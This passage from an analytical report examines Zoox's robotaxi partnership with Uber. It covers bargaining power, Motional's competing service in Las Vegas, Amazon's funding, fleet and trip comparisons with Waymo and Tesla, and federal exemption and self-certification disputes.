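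- **Nuro and Lucid:** Nuro supplies the software and Lucid the car. In November, Uber began driverless tests in four Bay Area cities, with a public launch planned for the first quarter of 2027, according to AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026). Houston is the second city, with a 2027 target, as dpa-AFX's *Uber, Nuro And Lucid To Launch Robotaxi Service In Houston By 2027* (2026) reported.
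- **Nvidia:** Khosrowshahi expects vehicles using the chip maker's technology in Los Angeles and San Francisco in 2027 and in 28 cities worldwide by 2028. The car maker Stellantis is to supply an initial 5,000 vehicles built on Nvidia's system, according to PYMNTS's *Uber Looks to AI and Autonomous Vehicles to Drive Next-Gen Growth*.
- **Rivian:** The electric car maker is developing both the vehicle and the software. Uber hopes to offer its robotaxis in San Francisco and Miami in 2028.

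The Nvidia programme matters most to Zoox because, if both companies keep to their schedules, the programme's vehicles will arrive on Uber in Los Angeles in the same year as Zoox's and could take the same trips.

But schedules like these often slip. Uber originally expected the Nuro and Lucid service to open in 2026. On the August call, an analyst asked whether Lucid could still deliver the cars it had promised, given recent news about the company. Khosrowshahi replied that Lucid's new chief executive was cutting costs and that Uber's large order gave Lucid guaranteed volume.

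Uber expects to go from about 700 driverless vehicles at the end of 2026 to more than 2,000 in 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). That would be less than 2% of the 120,000 vehicles in its commitments. Zoox's best argument in a negotiation is probably that it already has driverless vehicles carrying paying passengers, which most of Uber's American partners can't yet offer.

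### Two robotaxi companies for one request in Las Vegas

When the companies announced their agreement on 11 March, Khosrowshahi called Zoox "an ideal partner", PhocusWire reported. Two days later, Uber began offering rides in Las Vegas with Motional. Uber and Motional had signed a ten-year framework agreement in 2022 and run a ride-hailing pilot in the city that year.

Motional started with an operator behind the wheel of each car, a modified electric Hyundai Ioniq 5 (Motional, 2026). Major (2026), Motional's chief executive, wrote that the company wanted feedback from passengers before it removed the operators. It removed them on 2 December. That made Las Vegas the first American city with two driverless companies on Uber, according to Modern Robotics' *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026).

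Zoox and Motional both serve parts of the Las Vegas Strip and downtown, and their vehicles can fill requests for four of the same Uber ride types, including UberX. Someone who requests an UberX outside a casino might get a Zoox robotaxi, a Motional robotaxi or a human driver. If Zoox demanded a lower commission, Uber could send more of these requests to Motional or human drivers. Uber might already be able to do this under the current contract, unless it has promised Zoox a minimum number of trips.

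For now, Motional can't replace many Zoox rides. It started its driverless service with fewer than two dozen vehicles, according to AiSeek's *Motional starts driverless Uber robotaxi service with fewer than two dozen vehicles* (2026), and says broader growth depends on a new vehicle and cheaper technology. Uber's human drivers are a much bigger alternative, but they don't help Uber build a robotaxi business.

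Still, Motional's car meets the federal safety standards, so Uber could keep offering it if Zoox lost its exemption or failed to renew it in 2028. Uber's Nevada permit also covers ten times as many vehicles as Zoox's, which leaves plenty of room for other suppliers.

Motional has a weaker bargaining position than Zoox because its Las Vegas service has no separate app. If Uber offered it worse terms, Motional would have to sign with another platform or build an app before it could carry passengers without Uber, whereas Zoox could immediately switch to using only its own app.

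### What Zoox still does itself

Zoox can make that choice because it is vertically integrated and builds its own cars. "Because we're vertically integrated, we can do things that other companies can't," Levinson told Axios in the summer of 2026. For example, a rider can pair a phone with a Zoox over Bluetooth once, and every Zoox they hail afterwards will recognise it. That is a small convenience, and the cabin without a driver's seat is a better example of what Levinson means.

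The Uber agreement leaves most of this work with Zoox:

| Function | Ride booked in the Zoox app | Ride booked through Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving software | Zoox | Zoox |
| Vehicle design and manufacture | Zoox | Zoox |
| Depots, charging and repairs | Zoox | Zoox |
| Finding the rider and taking the booking | Zoox | Uber |
| Choosing which company's vehicle answers | Always a Zoox | Uber |
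| Collecting the fare | Zoox | Uber |

Uber only sells rides for Zoox, so Zoox doesn't depend on it for cars or technology. Selling rides needs far less capital than a factory or a depot. Nuro lacks that independence in its programme with Uber, because it needs Lucid to build the car and Uber to find the passengers.

This independence means Zoox has to do everything well. Waymo buys cars from Jaguar, Geely and Hyundai, so it can use another supplier if one of them runs into trouble, but a serious fault on Zoox's production line could stop its expansion altogether. Using partners doesn't remove the risk, as the questions about Lucid show. Zoox can at least fix problems in its own factory, while Uber can only press Lucid to do so.

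Vertical integration also makes an idle fleet more expensive. Zoox has to recover the cost of designing and manufacturing an unusual vehicle, and it can't sell spare ones to the public or put human drivers in them. It therefore risks what economists call a hold-up problem, in which a partner demands better terms at the next negotiation because the company has already spent money on something with few other uses. Zoox's own app gives it some protection if enough people use it.

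### Amazon as Zoox's funder

Levinson expects Zoox to spend "double-digit billions" to scale up its technology. That means at least $10 billion, which is more than eight times what Amazon reportedly paid for the company and about as much as Uber plans to invest across all its self-driving partners.

Levinson said Amazon understood from the start that the project would need more time and money than Zoox projected. He said Amazon loved the purpose-built robotaxi and would not have bought Zoox without it, because it opened "a whole new market for their customers". But he is describing the intentions of the company that funds Zoox, and Amazon did not respond when Axios asked about his remarks. Amazon is also spending heavily on data centres and chips for AI, which could leave less money for Zoox.

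Zoox can refuse a bad offer from Uber as long as Amazon keeps funding it, whereas a start-up with six months of cash left might have to agree to a large commission or exclusivity. But a wealthy parent can withdraw its support, as General Motors did when it closed Cruise. If Amazon became less patient, Zoox would need income sooner and would find it harder to turn Uber down.

### With about 100 vehicles

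At Zoox's present size, neither company would lose much if the deal ended. Even if 100 Zoox vehicles each made 25 trips a day for Uber, they would account for about one in every 17,000 trips on the platform. Zoox's own app seems to have enough customers at busy times, so Zoox would lose only some rides in quiet hours and the chance to learn how Uber's customers use its vehicles.

Uber's loss would be harder to measure. Zoox is one of the few American companies with a driverless service, and it joined Uber without giving up its own app. Khosrowshahi can cite that when he approaches other robotaxi companies that want to keep their own apps, or when investors ask what happens after Waymo. Its value to Uber as an example may have helped Zoox get reasonable terms despite its tiny fleet.

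Bargaining power between Zoox and Uber looks fairly even for now, for reasons that have little to do with the number of rides. Uber had grown to 215 million customers a month by the third quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), but Zoox couldn't carry many of them.

### With several thousand vehicles

A Zoox fleet of 3,000 would be larger than the whole driverless fleet Uber expects to have in 2027. That fleet would be hard to replace, so Uber would have good reason to offer Zoox a lower commission or promise it a minimum number of trips. Amazon would also have already paid for the vehicles. Khosrowshahi put the price of Lucid's car at $70,000 to $80,000, so 3,000 of them would cost $210 million to $240 million.

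But Zoox would have many more seats to fill. In the earlier example, a vehicle needs 15 trips a day to cover its costs and loses $50 a day at 10 trips. If Zoox's own app supplied 10 trips a day per vehicle, a fleet of 3,000 would lose $150,000 a day without Uber, or about $55 million a year. Zoox would badly need Uber's customers, and Uber would know it. If the app supplied 20 trips, the fleet would make money without Uber, and Zoox could treat trips from Uber as extra income.

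A larger fleet therefore strengthens Zoox's position with Uber only if Zoox's own app grows too. The 3,000 vehicles would need 45,000 trips a day to break even. Zoox's free service carried nearly 1 million riders in its eleven months, according to Axios, or about 3,000 a day.

### If robotaxi suppliers become interchangeable

Zoox would have the least bargaining power if several companies offered similar driverless rides in the same city. If another company with the same $5 running cost agreed to a $7 commission on the $15 trip, Uber would no longer accept less than $7 from Zoox, because it could get that much from the other company. With enough competing suppliers, the commission could approach $10, leaving each supplier with little more than the cost of running the trip.

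That could not last, since none of the suppliers could pay for vehicles and depots. Some would leave, and the rest could ask for more. Uber needs its suppliers to stay in business, which is one reason it is investing in them. But a company backed by Amazon or Hyundai could keep selling rides at a loss for a long time, which would hurt its competitors.

Zoox has two defences. It can move some of its rides to another platform, such as Lyft, if its contract with Uber allows this. It can also try to make people want a Zoox specifically. Its vehicle is distinctive enough for that, but Uber's customers can't currently request a Zoox, so riders who prefer one have to book through Zoox's own app. If most people just want the cheapest car that arrives soon, the unusual cabin won't help much.

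This case is still some way off in Las Vegas, where Motional has only two dozen cars. It could come sooner in Los Angeles, where Uber plans to work with Nvidia's partners as well as Zoox.

### What commentators and analysts made of the deal

Commentators in March and November wrote mostly about Uber's strategy and little about whether Zoox had got good terms. In March, Fortune's technology newsletter described the agreement as another example of Uber partnering with several robotaxi companies to avoid being tied too closely to one. It called Zoox slow to launch but "a clear innovator and frontrunner". "Innovator" is easier to defend than "frontrunner", since Zoox was not yet allowed to charge fares.

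Singh went further in November and called Uber's approach potentially its "most consequential strategic reversal". Uber had made that reversal years earlier, so the Zoox deal is better seen as evidence that the strategy can attract a company that already has its own app.

Szumski, an equity analyst at Morningstar, was more cautious on 4 November, twelve days before Zoox appeared on Uber. He kept his estimate of Uber's fair value at $76 a share and considered the stock fairly priced. He thought Uber was best off in partnerships where other companies own the vehicles. Because Waymo tends to enter new cities alone, he thought Uber was more likely to have to finance robotaxis and keep them on its own books.

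Szumski's note did not discuss Zoox, but Zoox is the kind of partner he would like Uber to have. It supplies and repairs its own vehicles, and its parent company pays for them. The value of the partnership is unlikely to show in Uber's share price, because a service with around 100 vehicles is too small to matter much to a company with nearly $60 billion in quarterly bookings. But Uber's shares fell in July over Waymo's plans, which suggests that investors care who supplies its robotaxis once the supplier is big enough.

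## How far the deal can close the gap with Waymo and Tesla

When Zoox launched on Uber in November, Technopolis News called the launch a boost to Zoox's distribution as the company worked to close the gap with Waymo and Tesla. Zoox trails Waymo on every published measure, but on some measures it is not clearly behind Tesla.

### What counts as being ahead

Fleet size is an imperfect comparison because a company can own robotaxis that carry nobody. By 26 November 2026, Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas, which are two-seat robotaxis with no steering wheel or pedals (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). Riders had logged only 518 of them. Their list probably misses some cars, since it depends on people noticing and reporting them. But Tesla registered 285 in a single day and is unlikely to have put them all into service at once.

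Paid trips per week are a better measure of a robotaxi business than rider counts, because each paid trip earns a fare. Zoox publishes rider counts, in which a family of four on one trip counts as four. By early August it had carried nearly 1 million riders, according to Axios. If the average trip carried two people, that is about 500,000 free trips in eleven months, or about as many trips as Waymo completes in a week.

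Counting cities gives San Francisco, where Waymo has over 1,200 vehicles, the same weight as Tampa, where it has a few dozen. The count itself is also uncertain. In *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, Herger (2026) put Waymo in 13 metropolitan areas but listed 14, and added that San José would make 15. Maps can mislead too. Waymo's latest California filing covers 6,298 census tracts, up from 1,796, but Hubbard notes that this is the area Waymo reports on, not necessarily where its rides took place.

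A company needs many driverless miles to show how rarely it crashes, but those miles are a poor guide to how much business it does. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo drove 18% more miles in California than in the second, while its rides fell by 3%.

The Tesla miles comparable to Zoox's are those its robotaxis have driven without anyone supervising, which totalled less than 2 million by the end of September. Tesla's customers have driven many more miles using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), software that steers and brakes while a human watches the road. European customers alone have driven over 160 million kilometres (about 100 million miles) with it, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*.

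Cost per trip will probably determine which companies eventually make money, but none of the three publishes it. California's data provide one small clue. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars about 162,000 times in the third quarter, or about four times per 100 rides. Hubbard found that the rate per mile had not changed since the previous quarter, so cars also need help when they drive empty. A company whose cars spend less time empty should therefore spend less on remote staff per paying passenger.

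### The latest figures

| | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | About 4,000 (October) | No total; 1,107 Cybercabs registered in Texas (November), plus Model Ys | 105 (July) |
| Trips per week | About 500,000 (August) | No figure | No figure |
| Cities | 15 (December) | 8 (December) | 4, one of them about to charge fares (August) |
| Driverless miles | Over 220 million (August) | Nearly 2 million (September) | Over 3 million (August) |
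| Las Vegas | Charging since September | Planned | Charging since August |
| Los Angeles | Over 900 vehicles (September) | Not among its driverless cities | Employees, family and friends only (November) |

Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, it takes Waymo less than a week to match Zoox's August total.

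Waymo also plans to grow much faster. It wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 and will pay for some of them from $5 billion of new debt, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the company hoped to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026, but that looks doubtful. Waymo had at least 3,800 vehicles at the start of September and about 4,000 in mid-October, so it would have to double its fleet in ten weeks after adding perhaps 200 vehicles in the previous seven.

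Herger's estimate of 4 million Waymo trips a month is too high. It starts from 1.4 million rides in the San Francisco Bay Area and scales them up by that area's share of the fleet. But Waymo's busiest month on record in all of California was September, with 1.53 million rides, so the 1.4 million looks like a statewide figure. If it is, the same method gives about 2.5 million a month, or a little under 600,000 a week, which is much closer to the figure in Axios.

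Zoox and Tesla are harder to rank. Zoox had more driverless miles in August than Tesla had at the end of September, but Tesla's total was growing by at least 10% a week. Tesla had announced its first million driverless miles only around the time the Cybercab went into service in early September, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. If both companies kept up their pace, Tesla passed Zoox some time in November.

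### Las Vegas and Los Angeles

Zoox and Uber are working together in two cities where Zoox's position is very different. In Las Vegas, Zoox began charging for rides a month before Waymo did (TechSpot, *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter*, 2026). Tesla lists the city among its next destinations, along with Phoenix and Jacksonville. According to TechSpot, Las Vegas suits robotaxis because the weather is mild and visitors are out at all hours.

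There seems to be no published figure for Waymo's fleet in Las Vegas, but its fleets elsewhere give some idea. On 1 September it had about 100 vehicles in Dallas, more than 50 each in Houston and Orlando, and only dozens in the three cities it opened that day. If Waymo started in Las Vegas on a similar scale, Zoox may well have had at least as many vehicles there.

In September, Waymo had over 900 vehicles in Los Angeles, covering more than 120 square miles. It has since enlarged that area, one of five it was expanding within a single week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). Zoox has not yet opened to the public in Los Angeles. By the time Uber's customers there can get a Zoox, many will have been riding in Waymos for two or three years.

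Tesla is not an immediate problem for Zoox in Los Angeles. All eight cities where Tesla runs driverless robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, and its next three are outside California.

### What Uber could add to 105 vehicles

Waymo makes 500,000 trips a week with 4,000 vehicles, which is 125 trips per vehicle a week, or about 18 a day. The table below applies that rate to Zoox. The second row adds the 30% that Uber says its platform contributes, a figure based on comparing different cities. The last column assumes that Waymo has 20,000 vehicles, each making as many trips as now, for a total of 2.5 million trips a week.

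| Zoox fleet | Trips per vehicle a week | Zoox trips a week | Compared with Waymo now | Compared with Waymo at 20,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 125 | 13,125 | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 105, with 30% more trips | 162.5 | 17,063 | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| 2,500 | 125 | 312,500 | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| 5,000 | 125 | 625,000 | 125% | 25% |

Even if Uber increases Zoox's trips by the full 30%, Zoox would go from providing 2.6% as many trips as Waymo to 3.4%. The extra 3,900 trips a week are about as many as 32 more vehicles would provide. Waymo has to add about 37 vehicles a day to grow its fleet from 4,000 to 20,000 by the end of 2027.

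The rate of 125 weekly trips per vehicle is rough because the trip count dates from August and the fleet count from October. Waymo's rate in California appears higher, at up to about 170, based on about 357,000 rides a week in September and a fleet of more than 2,100 vehicles. Either its cars elsewhere are much less busy or the August total of 500,000 weekly trips is out of date. But even at 170 trips each per week, 105 Zoox vehicles would complete fewer than 18,000, under 4% of that August total.

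A Zoox can probably match Waymo's rate if the rides are free. Between the Uber announcement in March and early August, Zoox's total rose from just over 300,000 riders to nearly 1 million, or about 33,000 a week. At two people per ride, that is 16,000 or 17,000 trips a week, or roughly 155 for each of 105 vehicles. Many of these were short trips along the Strip, and some of the riders may have been employees. Still, Zoox's vehicles were probably fairly busy before Uber sent them any riders. If so, Uber had less empty time to fill, and the 30% is optimistic.

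The calculation also counts every Zoox vehicle as being in paid service, which overstates the paid fleet. Some vehicles are in San Francisco, where rides are free, and others are in Santa Monica. The Nevada permit allows only 100 vehicles in any case.

None of these corrections changes the result much, because Zoox has only 105 vehicles. Either Uber's customers or Zoox's own waitlist could keep them busy, so for now Zoox gains far more from another hundred vehicles than from another million potential customers.

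### The factory and the next cities

Zoox builds its vehicles at its own factory in Hayward, California. It hopes to make 10,000 a year someday, according to Axios, and by August it had made a little more than 100 in total. The fleet grew by five or six vehicles a month, from about 50 in September 2025 to 105 in July 2026. At that pace, Zoox would need over thirty years to reach 2,500 vehicles.

Judging the factory by its slow start is unfair, because Zoox had little reason to hurry. Until the end of July 2026 it could not charge for rides, so each new vehicle only added to its losses. But Zoox hasn't shown that it can build faster. Building a hundred vehicles is closer to making prototypes than to mass production, because workers can still fix a badly fitting door by hand, which they couldn't do for ten thousand vehicles.

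Federal rules would also limit the factory's output. The exemption covers 2,500 vehicles a year, a quarter of what Zoox hopes to produce. Running the factory at full capacity would make sense only after NHTSA raised the limit or changed the safety standards so that Zoox no longer needed an exemption.

Levinson expects Zoox to spend at least $10 billion. Spread over 10,000 vehicles, that is $1 million each, which no taxi could earn back at ordinary fares. Over 100,000 vehicles, it is $100,000 each, which starts to look possible. Axios concluded that the payoff depends on how quickly Zoox can spread its investment over a huge fleet. Zoox has to build that fleet before Uber can help keep it busy.

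Beyond Las Vegas, San Francisco and Los Angeles, Zoox has carried riders in Austin and Miami. Neither will be easy to win, because Waymo has over 300 vehicles in Austin and over 200 in Miami, and Tesla runs driverless Model Ys in both cities. The announced Uber agreement covers neither. In Austin, Uber apparently can't add another robotaxi company until its exclusive arrangement with Waymo ends in January 2028. Until then, Zoox would have to find riders there through its own app or a platform other than Uber.

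Expanding to more cities would also spread Zoox's small fleet thinner. If it split 105 vehicles equally among five cities, each would have only 21, and riders would face long waits. Zoox will probably do better to build up its service in Las Vegas before opening in many other cities, even if it falls further behind Waymo in the number of cities it serves.

### Tesla's cars and its bet on the rules

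Like Zoox, Tesla makes its own vehicle, writes its own software and sells rides in its own app, but it turned Uber down. Tesla already knows how to mass-produce cars. It made 464,391 vehicles in the third quarter (Tesla, 2026), or about 5,000 a day, which equals Zoox's whole fleet roughly every half hour.

Few of those are Cybercabs. Tesla says its production line could make over 125,000 Cybercabs a year, but its quarterly production report doesn't give Cybercab output separately. The line started in July, and the 1,107 cars registered in Texas by late November would be less than 1% of a year's capacity. Tesla may have built others that it hasn't registered there.

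Passengers have been able to ride in Tesla's Cybercabs in Austin since 3 September, though TechSpot wrote three months later that the vehicle was "not yet available to the general public." TechSpot may have meant that people can't buy one, or that few have been offered a ride. In most cities where Tesla offers driverless rides, it still uses the Model Y, an ordinary car with a steering wheel.

Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so it faces the same federal standards that held Zoox back. Zoox eventually asked for an exemption, while Tesla certified that its car already complies. After NHTSA approved Zoox's exemption in July, Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* argued that the ruling would encourage Tesla to go ahead on its own. In the ruling, NHTSA acknowledged that it had "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" from self-driving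 software when deciding on exemptions. Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise and Lyft, told Axios that this helped Tesla, because doubts about its camera-only system would not count against its certification.

Grant's argument covers the software but not the missing equipment. NHTSA exempted Zoox from parts of eight standards, which it would hardly have needed to do if those standards did not apply to a car without a driver. Tesla may be relying on the view that they do not apply. On the day the Cybercab entered service, NHTSA opened an inquiry into an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency will consider how far Tesla's certification depended on deciding that certain standards were "inapplicable to the Cybercab", according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). It sent Tesla 21 requests for information, granted part of the extra time Tesla wanted, and set a deadline of 30 October.

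*Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026) contrasts Tesla with Zoox, which petitioned and won approval. The contrast is accurate but incomplete, because Zoox had first self-certified its vehicle and petitioned only after NHTSA found apparent failures. Zoox received its first exemption more than two years after NHTSA's inquiry into it began. If Tesla's case takes as long, Tesla could have tens of thousands of Cybercabs on the road before NHTSA decides. The inquiry into Tesla has evidently not stopped it from adding cars, since the record day for registrations came almost three months after that inquiry began.

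If Tesla lost the dispute over its self-certification of the Cybercab, an exemption on Zoox's terms would let it deploy only 2,500 Cybercabs a year, 2% of what its production line can make. To put more robotaxis on the road, it would have to use the Model Y or wait for new rules. NHTSA has begun work on eight rule changes, including those on brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors, but the present standards stay in force until it finishes, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026).

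New rules could free Zoox from its limit as well. But Tesla would gain more at first, because it has a production line ready and Zoox does not. The Uber agreement does not protect Zoox from that. If Tesla can put 20,000 cheap Cybercabs into Las Vegas and Los Angeles, Zoox will have to compete on price in both apps.

### Why the deal could matter more than these numbers

Zoox can compete in Las Vegas because riders there care about which cars are nearby, not how many a company has nationwide. It has stops at the big hotels, perhaps as many vehicles in the city as Waymo, and a place in the Uber app, which most visitors already have. Zoox could become the first robotaxi that tourists from all over the country try. It would still be tiny next to Waymo nationally, but it would have a strong position in one profitable city.

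The more important argument is that if the factory works, Zoox's own app might not attract enough riders. Going from 105 vehicles to 2,500 would multiply the fleet by 24, perhaps in a year or two, and the app would need 24 times as many trips to keep each vehicle equally busy. Waymo needed years to build its customer base in San Francisco. Even Waymo's fleet may have grown faster than demand, as Hubbard suggested when the share of empty miles in California rose this year.

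Uber already has enough customers to keep Zoox's vehicles busy. A fleet of 2,500 would need 312,500 trips a week, about one in every 1,000 on Uber's platform. Busy vehicles would also help Levinson persuade Amazon to pay for the next few thousand. Zoox and Amazon haven't given this as a reason for the deal, but it is the best one for a company that expects to grow quickly.

### Why it could matter less

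Zoox could have waited to sign with Uber, which wants more robotaxi suppliers and would surely have welcomed Zoox in 2027 or 2028 with a thousand vehicles to offer. If so, the deal should be compared with a later agreement, perhaps on better terms. Signing early gave Zoox some practice, a few months of extra rides and a working connection between the two companies' systems. These gains are useful but small next to the difference between 105 vehicles and 4,000.

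Waymo and Tesla can also respond while Zoox fills its cars. Waymo has used Uber and Lyft where it chose to, and it could do so again in Las Vegas if Zoox's deal goes well. Rivals can add a second app more easily than Zoox can build a large driverless fleet, which takes years.

The second argument is stronger for the next year or so. Zoox can't sell rides in vehicles it doesn't have, and even a large increase from Uber would be equivalent to adding only a few dozen vehicles. The first argument becomes stronger once Zoox has more vehicles than its own customers can keep busy, probably at several hundred in Las Vegas. To reach that number, Zoox will need a Nevada permit that covers more vehicles and a factory that makes more in a week than it has been making in a month.
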